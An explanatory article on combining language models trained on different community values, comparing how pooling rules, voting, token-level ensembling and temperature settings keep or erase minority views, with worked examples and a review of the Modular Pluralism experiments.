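# Combining language models trained on different values: are minority values kept or averaged away?

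## What does it mean to keep or to average away a minority value?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. People disagree about which answers deserve approval, especially on moral and political questions, and the further training tends to pull the model towards whatever most raters prefer. To address this, researchers in pluralistic alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reflect the variety of human values, have proposed training several models, each on the values of one community or on one moral priority, and combining them into a single system. The combined system may still express a view found in only a few of the models, or held by only a few of the people they represent. It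 may also lose that view in the average, and the two results can look alike from the outside.

### Why anyone combines models

Single models match human moral judgments when people agree, but match them poorly when people disagree. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* with their Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 verdicts from other users. They had each model judge a dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. Across all dilemmas, the shares differed by an average of 0.25 for the best single models, from OpenAI's GPT family, and 0.22 for a "council" that drew its verdicts from several models. On dilemmas where people split about evenly, the gap rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the council.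 If people split 50 to 50, a gap of 0.34 means the model splits 84 to 16. The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values, with the ten most common making up 81.6% of all the values mentioned, compared with 35.2% in human explanations.

All these verdicts come from one English-language forum, and the models date from early 2025 or before. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that newer versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT matched the majority label of human annotators in 88 to 89% of cases, but the moral principles behind the labels overlapped much less. Agreement with a majority label doesn't show whether minority values were kept. Russo and colleagues also narrowed the gap without combining models, by instructing a model to judge by value profiles sampled from the reasons people had given. This cut the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300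 new dilemmas. The council gained only 0.03 over the best single models, perhaps because general-purpose models already lean the same way, which is a reason to train them to differ before combining them.

### Making a value-specialised model

A value-specialised model is a language model that someone has trained further so that its answers express one set of values or one community's outlook. The work starts from a base model, which here means any existing model that serves as the starting point. Retraining all its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) for every community would be expensive, so most teams leave them fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. If W is the matrix of parameters in one layer of the model, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, A and B, and the layer computes with

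W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

where r, the rank, is the narrow dimension of the two matrices and α is a scaling constant. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and an adapter of rank 16 about 131,000. Since training changes only A and B, one base model can serve many communities, each with its own adapter.

The training material can be a community's own writing. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained six community models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning texts from news outlets and social media. The material can also be survey answers. In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn that one model for all groups may average out real differences in values. They first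 train a shared adapter on questions with randomly drawn answers, so that it learns only the survey format, and then train a separate adapter for each country, gender or age group. A third source is preference data, which consists of pairs of responses marked with the one a member of the group preferred.

The choice of training data can remove a minority's answers before any models are combined. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the training target for each question is the group's most common answer. If 60% of a community would tell a patient first and 40% would tell the family first, the training data contains only the first answer, and no later step can recover the second from that data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trains on individual respondents' answers instead, so minority answers stay in the data.

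Even a model trained on suitable text may represent its group poorly. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested adapters that other researchers had trained on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. They compared the adapters' answers to 193 World Values Survey questions with those of ten demographic groups. On single questions, the adapters matched the groups more closely than a general model told to play a member of the group. Neither method reproduced which opinions go together in the human answers, though the instructed model did marginally better on that test. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls the assumption that each community model represents its population strong and difficult to test. A combined model can therefore preserve a component's views perfectly and still misrepresent the group that component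 is meant to represent.

### Five combination rules

Each model in a combination is a component, and the procedure that turns the components into one system or one answer is the combination rule. Pooling averages the probabilities that the components give to each possible answer. Weight merging averages the components' parameters into a single model. Routing keeps the components separate and uses a router, a small trained part of the system, to choose which of them handles a question. *ReMix* (2026) describes the version in which the router chooses among LoRA adapters for each input. In summarising, each component writes a comment and another model condenses the comments into one response. In debating, the components exchange arguments, usually over several rounds, before a vote, a judge or a final draft settles the answer.

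### A doctor, a diagnosis and three answers

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A doctor must decide whom to tell about a patient's terminal diagnosis. Answer A is to tell the patient first, answer B is to tell the family first, and answer C is to follow hospital policy, whatever it is. One component represents a majority community, 70% of the population, and another represents a minority community, the remaining 30%.

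| | A: patient first | B: family first | C: hospital policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority model | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Minority model | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Whole population | 0.563 | 0.247 | 0.190 |

The last row is correct if each model represents its community accurately. For example, the share of B is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.80. This is a conflict question, meaning that the component models give different answers. On a consensus question, such as whether the doctor may sell the diagnosis to a newspaper, the two models would agree and most combination rules would do little harm.

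A minority value can be one held by a small share of people, such as the 30% who would mostly tell the family first, or one represented by a small share of the component models. These shares can easily differ. With one model for each community and equal weights, the family-first view has half of the influence, although 30% of people hold it. If an engineer replaces the patient-first model with two, one trained on a doctors' forum and one on a patients' forum, the family-first share drops to a third, although nobody in the population has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the general point that the result of equal weighting depends on how the designer divides up the perspectives.

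"Minority" can also mean an answer with a low probability. C has a probability of 0.19 in both models because everyone gives it a little support, though no community prefers it. B has a probability of 0.247 in the population because one group is nearly sure of it. B would have the same probability if every person chose it about one time in four, but then there would be no family-first community. Below, "minority view" means an answer or value that a smaller share of the reference population holds.

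### Three targets

Whether a combined system has kept the minority view depends on how it is supposed to handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three targets that most later work has adopted.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a system is Overton-pluralistic if its response includes them all, for example by setting them out side by side. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a window drawn too wide gives a fringe claim false balance.

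Steerable pluralism requires a system to answer a question in a way that faithfully follows from a stated perspective, which may be a culture, a school of thought or a single value. The designer has to choose which perspectives to allow, and labels that are too broad can lead to stereotypes.

Distributional pluralism requires a system to give each answer as often as members of a reference population do. Someone must first choose that population (the patients on this ward, the town, the country), and the system reproduces common opinions in proportion even when they are harmful.

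A system can meet one of these targets and miss another. Suppose a system always answers the doctor's question with a page that sets out A, B and C and the reasons for each. It meets the Overton target but misses the steerable one, because a relative who asks for advice in keeping with a family-first tradition gets the same page. A second system gives a one-line answer drawn at random, with A in 56.3% of cases, B in 24.7% and C in 19%. It meets the distributional target exactly, but each reader sees only one option, and the relative who asks for a family-first answer gets "tell the patient" more than half the time.

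The targets can conflict in substance as well as format. Suppose a tenth of the population favoured an answer outside any sensible Overton window. The distributional target would require the system to give that answer one time in ten, and the Overton target would forbid it. Sorensen and colleagues write that a single model may be unable to satisfy every definition. Feng and colleagues' system uses a different method for each target. It summarises the community models' comments for the Overton target, selects one model's comment for the steerable target, and pools the models' outputs with population weights for the distributional target.

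### How far apart two distributions are

For the distributional target, most of the literature uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let p and q be the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same answer, and let m = (p + q)/2. Then

distance(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m) )

with the sums running over all the answers. The distance is zero when the distributions are identical. Take a question with two answers on which people split 70 to 30, and a model that always gives the majority answer. P is (1, 0), Q is (0.7, 0.3) and the midpoint is (0.85, 0.15). With logarithms to base 2 the two sums are 0.234 and 0.104, half their total is 0.169, and the square root is 0.41. With natural logarithms the same model scores 0.34. Wu and Bodhwani advise authors to state the base, and to say whether they report the distance or its square, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Without that,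 figures from two papers may not be comparable.

Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance before and after the further training that turns models into assistants. On survey questions, the distance from the answers of people in the United States rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's LLaMA2 13B. In his 2025 dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen again found that current instruction training makes models match human distributions less well, though models without it follow instructions poorly. A model that has gone through such training may have lost some of the spread of opinion before anyone combines it with another.

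### Preserved, diluted, blended, misplaced

Combining models can have four outcomes for a minority view. The first is that the view is preserved, meaning it appears as often as the target requires, or in the contexts where the target requires it. For the distributional target, this means B makes up about a quarter of the answers to the doctor's question. For the steerable target, it means the relative who asks for a family-first answer gets one. The second is that the view is diluted, meaning it still appears, but less often or less clearly than it should. For example, B might make up only 5% of answers, or an answer might include half a sentence on the family after four paragraphs on the patient's right to know.

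Blending replaces the minority view with a compromise. If the combined system mostly answers C, it favours an option that each component rated far below its own favourite. Hospital policy may be a decent compromise, and a committee might well choose it on purpose, but neither community holds it as its view, and it includes nothing of the family-first view.

A misplaced view appears in the wrong context or under the wrong group's name. One example is the system that draws its one-line answers at random. It gives B the right share of the time overall, but it gives B to minority and majority families equally often, 24.7% of the time. The minority community's own model would give its families B 80% of the time, while majority families hardly ever want it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a more extreme case with two groups of equal size and two answers. In one group 80% of people prefer the first answer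 and in the other 20% do, but the model swaps the two percentages. The overall distance is zero because the population and the model both split evenly, yet the model is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

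## What does pooling the models' answers do to a minority view?

Pooling works on probabilities, so we can calculate its effect on the family-first view in the doctor's question. The formulas are older than language models. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews statisticians' methods for merging several experts' numerical opinions about an uncertain quantity. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives typical cases, such as climate experts who must give a government one report and jurors who must agree on the facts. These people disagree about something that has a true answer, and a good rule brings the group closer to it. The two communities in the hospital disagree about what a doctor owes to whom, not about an estimate, so a rule that works well for the climate experts may work badly for them.

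| Rule | Weights | A: patient first | B: family first | C: hospital policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling (arithmetic average) | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.563 | 0.247 | 0.190 |
| Linear pooling | equal | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.190 |
| Logarithmic pooling (geometric average) | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.486 | 0.084 | 0.430 |
| Logarithmic pooling | equal | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.515 |
| Majority vote | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

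### Linear pooling

If component k gives answer x the probability p_k(x) and has the weight w_k, and the weights sum to one, linear pooling gives x the probability

P(x) = Σ w_k · p_k(x)

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this is the same sum that produced the whole-population row of the earlier table, so linear pooling meets the distributional target.

Weighting each component by its group's share of the population works only if the groups don't overlap, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. A system with one component for nurses and another for people over 60 would count a 62-year-old nurse twice.

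Linear pooling has the marginalization property defined in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), so adding up the shares of several answers before pooling gives the same total as adding them up afterwards. The family-first share is therefore 24.7% whether the questionnaire lists A and C separately or combines them as "don't start with the family". Averaging keeps a dissenting model from being squeezed out, but it also limits accuracy. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear pool's accuracy is exactly the weighted average of its components' accuracies, so it is never higher than that of the best component.

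A pool that reproduces the spread of opinion may still be a poor guide to a single decision. Stone (1961), in *The Opinion Pool*, asked when a decision based on the pooled opinion would be at least as good as the worst decision any member would have made alone. He could guarantee this only under certain conditions, and one of his two theorems covers only groups of two. Linear pooling suits a system that simulates a population, or one that can give different people different answers. It is little help to a hospital that has to adopt one practice for every ward if it recommends the family-first practice on a quarter of its runs.

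### Logarithmic pooling

Logarithmic pooling, also known as a product of experts, multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them:

P(x) = (1/Z) · Π p_k(x)^w_k

where Z is the sum of the products over all the answers, so that the results add up to one. For A the product is 0.8^0.7 × 0.01^0.3, or 0.215. For B it is 0.01^0.7 × 0.8^0.3, or 0.037, and for C it is 0.19. The three add up to 0.442, and dividing by that sum gives the 0.486, 0.084 and 0.430 in the table. The family-first view has lost two thirds of its share. Hospital policy, which both components rated at 0.19, has more than doubled.

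With equal weights, C becomes the most likely answer, although neither component prefers it. This is blending, as defined earlier. It can also happen with unequal weights, since C becomes more likely than A once the majority component's weight falls below about 0.67.

The cause is that logarithmic pooling averages the experts' log odds. As *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains, a probability close to zero has log odds so low that the other experts can hardly raise the average. Its example pools the forecasts 0.001 and 0.5 with equal weights and gets about 0.03, where linear pooling gives 0.25. In the doctor's case, B's logarithmic share therefore depends on exactly how small a probability the *majority* component gives it. If that component gave B 0.001 instead of 0.01 and moved the difference to A, B's linear share would fall from 0.247 to 0.241, but its logarithmic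 share would fall from 0.084 to 0.018. If the component gave B zero, logarithmic pooling would remove B altogether. These changes could occur without any change in the minority community, and a survey of a few hundred people in the majority could hardly tell 0.01 from 0.001.

Chan and colleagues describe the two rules as solutions to two different minimisation problems. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) is large when P often gives answers that Q hardly ever gives. Linear pooling produces the distribution P that minimises Σ w_k KL(p_k‖P), so it avoids leaving out anything that a component often gives. Logarithmic pooling minimises Σ w_k KL(P‖p_k), so it avoids giving anything that some component hardly ever gives. Chan and colleagues call these behaviours coverage-seeking and consensus-seeking, and place both rules in one family of averages. The rule at the consensus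 end of that family takes, for each answer, the lowest probability that any component gives it. For the doctor's question, those probabilities are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.19, and after rescaling C gets 90%.

That rule did best overall in the experiments, which combined two prompts for one model, or two different models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters each. On a task of sorting words alphabetically, Llama 3.1 8B put 37.1% of its probability on correct answers with the better of two prompts. Combining the prompts raised this to 43.2% with the lowest-probability rule and 41.2% with logarithmic pooling, but only 37.5% with linear pooling. The other tasks were database queries, school mathematics, structured data files and exam questions, and all but the exam questions showed gains. A program can mark the answers to all these tasks right or wrong. When two prompts or models favour the same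 answer to such a task, their agreement is evidence that it is correct, so a rule that concentrates on shared answers should do well. On a question where values conflict, the overlap contains only the answers both sides can tolerate, so engineers who choose a pooling rule by its benchmark scores will tend to choose one that erases minority views.

A short derivation shows what logarithmic pooling does to the values themselves. Suppose that each component started from the same base model p₀, and that training made it earn a reward r_k while paying a penalty of strength β for drifting away from p₀. The ideal result of such training is

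p_k(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r_k(x)/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Multiplying the components with their weights gives p₀(x) · exp(Σ w_k r_k(x)/β), which is the model that training on the *weighted average of the rewards* would have produced. Logarithmic pooling thus averages the values first and answers from the average. Linear pooling keeps each set of values whole and uses each for its share of the answers. C comes off tolerably under both rewards while A and B each do terribly under one of them, and so C gains.

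That result is sometimes the right one. A hospital that prints one leaflet for everybody may well prefer a dull sentence that offends nobody to a firm one that a third of its patients find shocking. The rule also does no harm where the components agree completely. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) lists unanimity preservation among the rule's properties, meaning that pooling identical opinions returns that same opinion. But the property covers only complete agreement. Although both components gave C a probability of 0.19, the pool gives it 0.43 because they disagreed about A and B.

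Logarithmic pooling lacks the marginalization property, so merging two answers can change the pooled share of a third. If the questionnaire merges A and C, the majority component gives 0.99 to the merged answer and 0.01 to B, the minority component gives 0.20 and 0.80, and the pooled share of B drops from 0.084 to 0.057, although neither component's probability for B has changed. Logarithmic pooling does have external Bayesianity, which *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) ties to weights that sum to one. This means the result is the same whether new evidence is applied to every expert's opinion before pooling or to the pooled opinion afterwards. Linear pooling lacks this property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a finding that no formula can have both properties, and also the objection that neither is a fair test, since a pooled distribution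 isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. The objection seems right for a population, in which perhaps nobody is 56% for telling the patient and 25% for telling the family.

External Bayesianity assumes that all the experts receive the same evidence. If each has their own evidence, the corresponding requirement leads to multiplicative pooling, as *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) recounts from Dietrich and List's work. In its simplest form, this means multiplying the probabilities without shrinking them by weights. For the doctor's question, this gives 15% for A, 15% for B and 69% for C. Two radiologists who have looked at different scans might reasonably pool their opinions this way, but the two communities do not have separate evidence.

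### Majority voting

In a majority vote, each component picks its top answer, and the answer with the most total weight wins. The majority component picks A and the minority component picks B, so A wins by 0.7 to 0.3 every time. Taking the most likely answer from either pool with those weights has the same effect. The vote ignores how strongly each component favours its answer, and a community with 49% of the weight has no more influence on the result than one with 5%.

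Some systems vote over sampled answers, which removes a minority view more gradually. Suppose a system draws three answers from the linear pool and returns the one that appears at least twice, or a random one if all three differ. A's share rises from 56.3% to 64.7%, and B's falls from 24.7% to 20.6%. With more draws, B's share approaches zero. Voting is a check on reliability for a sum or a date, but not for a question of values.

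Compromise answers do better under voting rules that use full rankings. Under the Borda count, each component gives two points to the answer it ranks first out of three, one to the second and none to the last. C comes second for both components, so with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it scores 1.0, against 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. With equal weights, all three tie. The example is also relevant to single models, because An and Du (2026) report in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that common methods of training on human preferences implicitly apply a Borda count, even when their designers intend no particular voting rule.

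Voting makes sense when a group needs one decision and its members accept majority rule, or when a question has a correct answer and the voters' mistakes are independent. But on a question where people's values conflict, voting can't reproduce the distribution of their views, however the votes are weighted.

### One component for the whole answer, or an average at every word

The calculations so far used probabilities for whole answers. But a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and most systems that pool models average their probabilities for the next token, draw a token from the average, and repeat. Chan and colleagues note that this is a biased approximation to pooling whole answers.

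Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, proved that picking one model at random for each word, with the weights as the probabilities, and using only that model's prediction gives the next word exactly the same distribution as the full average. They propose this to save computing time, because only one model has to run at each step, and measured speeds 1.78 to 2.68 times those of ordinary averaging. The result makes the bias easy to see, because it means a word-by-word average is equivalent to a text whose author may change after every word. The alternative is to pick a model once and let it write the whole answer.

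Suppose the doctor asks whom to tell first and who should then decide about treatment. The majority component always outputs "the patient" for both questions, and the minority component always outputs "the family", whatever the text already contains.

| Method | Patient, patient | Family, family | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component writes the whole answer | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Fixed-weight average at each choice | 49% | 9% | 42% |
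| Average with updated weights | 70% | 30% | 0% |

With fixed weights, the system has a 30% chance of following the minority at each of the two choices, so it gives the minority's complete answer 9% of the time. In 42% of cases it gives a mixture that neither component would write, such as telling the patient first and then leaving the treatment decision to the family. With three such choices, the complete minority answer falls to 2.7% and the mixtures rise to 63%.

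Each individual choice still favors the family's view 30% of the time, so a test that looks at one choice at a time won't detect a problem. Survey questions with a one-letter answer involve only one choice, so the methods agree exactly on them. A good survey score for a word-by-word pool is therefore no evidence about its longer answers.

The example is a severe case. Most language models adapt to the text in front of them, so a minority component given "tell the patient first" may well continue in the same spirit. If both components always did this, the fixed-weight average would also give 70% and 30%. Real components probably fall somewhere in between, and the loss is worse the more training has made them stick to their own views regardless of context.

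Fixed weights go wrong because they ignore what the text so far reveals about its author. Once the answer has begun with "the family", the minority component almost certainly supplied it, yet the majority component still gets 70% of the say in the next choice. Bayes' rule corrects this by multiplying each weight by the probability that the component gave to the text so far:

w_k(text) = w_k · p_k(text) / Σ_j w_j · p_j(text)

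If each component is 99% sure at every choice, then after "the family" the minority component's weight is 0.3 × 0.99 / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01), or 0.977. After "the patient" it is 0.004. The correction is exact, because averaging with the updated weights gives the next word the probability

P(next | text) = Σ w_k · p_k(text + next) / Σ w_k · p_k(text)

When we multiply these fractions along the answer, each numerator cancels with the next denominator. This leaves Σ w_k · p_k(whole answer), the linear pool of whole answers.

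*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) used this rule to combine models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, each specialised in one kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing. The updated weights concentrated on a few components, even as the number of components grew. *DEMix Layers* (2021) had earlier used the same kind of weights to mix the specialists' outputs inside the network, before the final probabilities were computed. Both methods were designed to predict text of unknown origin, so they use all the preceding text to set the weights. In a system meant to represent several sets of values, a question written in the style of the minority's forum therefore shifts the weights towards the minority component before the answer begins. That may suit the family who wrote it, but the answers no longer follow population shares. A designer who wants those shares has to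 reset the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 at the first word of the answer.

Logarithmic pooling has no such easy fix. The probability of a next word is a sum over every way the text might go on, and pooling these sums logarithmically gives a different result from pooling the probabilities of whole texts and then summing. Chan and colleagues showed the effect with GPT-2, an old and small model, using the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions and scored each one by multiplying its probabilities under the two prompts, either word by word or for the finished text. Word-by-word scores were too high for bland phrases such as "a great guy", because each word is acceptable after both prompts, and too low for "Carl Sagan". The whole-text scores correlated at 0.958 with those from a prompt that asked for a physicist and author outright, and the word-by-word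 scores at only 0.090.

The proposed remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, grows many partial answers side by side and periodically replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. With ten partial answers, it took nearly five seconds on a task that a single model finished in about a third of a second, and over a minute when the two models split words into tokens differently. Sampling more faithfully from the pooled distribution does not preserve the minority view. In the two-choice example, where each model is 99% sure, logarithmic pooling gives the complete family answer about 1.9% of the time, whether it pools word by word or over whole answers.

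### Temperature and greedy decoding

Even a pool with the right probabilities can produce answers that hardly ever contain the minority view. Most systems adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature before they draw a word or an answer. At temperature T, each probability becomes P(x)^(1/T), rescaled so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures favour the most likely answers. Greedy decoding, the limit as T goes to zero, always picks the most likely answer. Temperature changes the doctor's answers from the linear pool as follows.

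| Temperature | A: patient first | B: family first | C: hospital policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.295 | 0.259 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.247 | 0.190 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.147 | 0.087 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

It matters a great deal whether the system applies temperature before or after pooling. If it first applies a temperature of 0.5 to each component, the pooled shares of A, B and C are 0.663, 0.284 and 0.053, and the family-first view does better than it did without a temperature adjustment. If each component always gives its top answer, the pool gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. C disappears instead, because every component gives it a little support but none ranks it first. A low temperature removes whatever is small in the distribution it is applied to, so a designer who wants sharper answers without losing the minority view should lower the temperature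 of the components and not of the pool. With logarithmic pooling the order makes no difference, because pooling and temperature both raise probabilities to powers.

Word-by-word greedy decoding is less predictable because it depends on phrasing as well as opinion. Suppose the majority's 56.3% is spread evenly over three openings, "Tell the patient", "Inform the patient" and "Speak to the patient", and family-first answers always begin with "Ask". Each majority opening then has a probability of about 0.19 and "Ask" has 0.247, so the system gives the minority answer every time. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes a method that pools only at selected words and corrects a related scattering of probability, which arises when models split the same word into different tokens. One correction replaces the arithmetic average with the geometric average, and the method then takes the most probable word.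 Both steps probably help when there is a correct word to find. But on a conflict question, the geometric average shrinks the minority's share, and always taking the top word then removes most of what is left.

Published figures may not show any of this. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, the answers it produces when sampled, and the percentages it reports when asked are three different quantities. They ask researchers to state the temperature and the number of samples. The linear pool gives the family-first view a probability of 24.7%, but at a temperature of 0.2, people who use the system will see it in about one in sixty answers.

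## What did the first broad test of combined community models find?

The calculations for the doctor's question assumed components with firm views and a rule that works directly on their probabilities. Systems that people have built fit these assumptions less neatly. In 2024, *Modular Pluralism* tested one such system against all three targets, using six tasks, and later papers still use it as a baseline. The system's models (Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and ChatGPT from the GPT-3.5 period) date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are for models two or three years old.

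### Six small models and a large one

Six community models each write a comment on a question, and a larger general-purpose model, here called the main model, reads the comments and answers the question. The system needs only the main model's text and answer probabilities, so the main model can be a commercial one whose parameters are secret. The team estimated that six models with seven billion parameters each add about 10% to the computation required by a main model with 405 billion parameters.

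Each of the six Mistral adapters was trained with one pass through its own collection of texts. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) supplied the collections, one from news and one from Reddit for each of three political leanings. For news, it relied on AllSides, a site that rates the leanings of media outlets. According to *POLITICS* (2022), which describes the news data, the articles came from 11 outlets and covered only US politics. For Reddit, the 2023 paper used existing lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums and treated non-political forums as the "centre", so that component may represent hobbyists better than political moderates. The pool has no component for a religion, an age group or a region of the world.

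It is also unclear how much the six models differ. When Feng, Park and colleagues trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on the same collections, the models' scores on a questionnaire of 62 political statements mostly shifted only slightly. In the largest shift, RoBERTa moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 to 10 after training on left-leaning Reddit. The *Modular Pluralism* team reported no test of any community model by itself. In the worked example about putting an injured animal out of its misery, none of the six comments opposes it.

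The main model uses the comments in a different way for each target.

For the Overton target, the model receives the question, all six comments, and the instruction "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages." The instruction does not require it to include every view or to state how many comments shared a given view.

For the steerable target, the main model reads the six comments, chooses the one that best reflects the value or group the user named, and writes an answer based on it. The model has to choose one even if none fits. If the relative in the hospital asked for family-first advice, the model would have to choose from six comments shaped by American political media.

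For the distributional target, the main model answers a multiple-choice question six times, each time with a different community model's comment in the prompt. The system then averages the six sets of probabilities by linear pooling. All six sets come from the main model, so the community models affect the result only through their comments. The formula allows population weights, such as the shares of registered Democrats and Republicans, but the experiments weighted all six communities equally.

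The team compared the system with three simpler methods. The first was the main model with no special instruction. The second added a sentence to the prompt asking for diverse values and perspectives. The third was a router, in which the main model read descriptions of the six community models, chose one, and used its comment to answer. The team ran every test on versions of each main model from before and after assistant training.

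### Covering many values in one answer

Value Kaleidoscope is a dataset of everyday and political situations, each with a list of relevant values and an explanation of how each value applies. For the Overton target, the team took 3,132 situations and counted how many of the listed values each answer covered. They used an entailment model, a program that judges whether one sentence implies another. A value counted as covered if the model judged that at least one sentence in the answer implied the value's explanation.

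| Main model (assistant version) | Plain | Diversity prompt | Router | Six comments summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 31.1% | 25.9% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 26.5% | 27.9% | 25.9% | 37.6% |

Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with the comments than without them, but the comments raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score from 17.1% to 29.4% and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 19.3% to 36.3%. Summarising six comments is hard, and a weak main model may do it badly. Even the best results in this comparison left out more than 60% of the listed values.

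These percentages depend heavily on the entailment model. ChatGPT with the six comments covered 29.0% of values according to the first entailment model and 54.9% according to a second. The assistant version of ChatGPT scored higher under the first, but the version without assistant training scored higher under the second, at 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the combined system covered more values than its rivals under both entailment models, which is stronger evidence than any single percentage. On health questions, however, *VITAL* (2025) found that the diversity prompt covered more values than *Modular Pluralism* across the models it tested.

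The list of values is also an imprecise measure. A program generated the entries and people then reviewed them, as Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) explain in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. When they cleaned the data for their own test, only 48% of the samples were free of redundant perspectives, so one sentence can earn credit for several entries that express nearly the same idea. Wu and Bodhwani add that a system can raise its coverage by producing more views, including views that nobody supports. The dataset also doesn't record how many people hold each value, so an answer that covers 40% of the list may include only values that nearly everyone shares and miss those held by a minority.

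The team also asked five annotators to compare 100 pairs of answers, with ChatGPT as the main model, and choose the one that better reflected pluralistic values. GPT-4 judged 600 pairs in the same way. The system's win rate beat that of its strongest rival, the diversity prompt, by 45.8% in one evaluation and 16.5% in the other. In the paper's text, the larger margin comes from the human annotators, but a figure caption lists the two numbers in the opposite order. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). They judged whether an answer looked pluralistic, which is an easier test to pass than the one a minority would care about, whether the answer included its position and described it correctly.

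### Following a stated value or group

The first steering task used 21,840 pairs of a situation and a value, also from Value Kaleidoscope. The system had to decide whether the value supports the situation, opposes it or could do either. A simpler version left out the "either" cases.

| Accuracy (assistant versions) | Plain | Diversity prompt | Router | One comment chosen from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
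| ChatGPT, three options | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| ChatGPT, two options | 84.0% | 85.1% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, three options | 21.0% | 27.9% | 35.0% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, two options | 34.3% | 39.9% | 54.7% | 71.2% |

Nearly all of ChatGPT's gain came from the task with the "either" option. With two options, the system beat the diversity prompt by only 0.4 points. Reading several comments perhaps helps a model recognize that a value can support either side, which is useful on a conflict question but different from representing a particular community's views.

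The router lowered ChatGPT's score by 14.5 points with three options and 15 with two. Llama 3 8B also lost about 14 points with three options. Llama 2 13B improved with the router, but its plain version had done no better than chance. The losses probably occurred because the router chose among descriptions of political media before any comment existed, and a description such as "right-leaning news" is little guide to whether compassion supports putting down an injured animal. A poorly matched comment could then mislead a main model that would have answered well alone. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged the router, because the team added a sentence asking for a comment "with respect to the value" to the prompts for the diversity method and its own system, but lists no such addition for the router. The 45.5% result is therefore evidence against choosing a single poorly matched model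 by its description, but a router with suitable models to choose from might do far better.

The second steering task used OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion surveys that records respondents' party, ideology, religion, race, education, income, region and sex. The team told the system which group to represent on 22,378 questions and counted how often its most likely answer matched that group's most common answer. With ChatGPT, the system's accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 53.1% for the plain model and 46.0% for the router. With Llama 2 13B, it was 50.8%, compared with 45.6% for the diversity prompt, the next best method.

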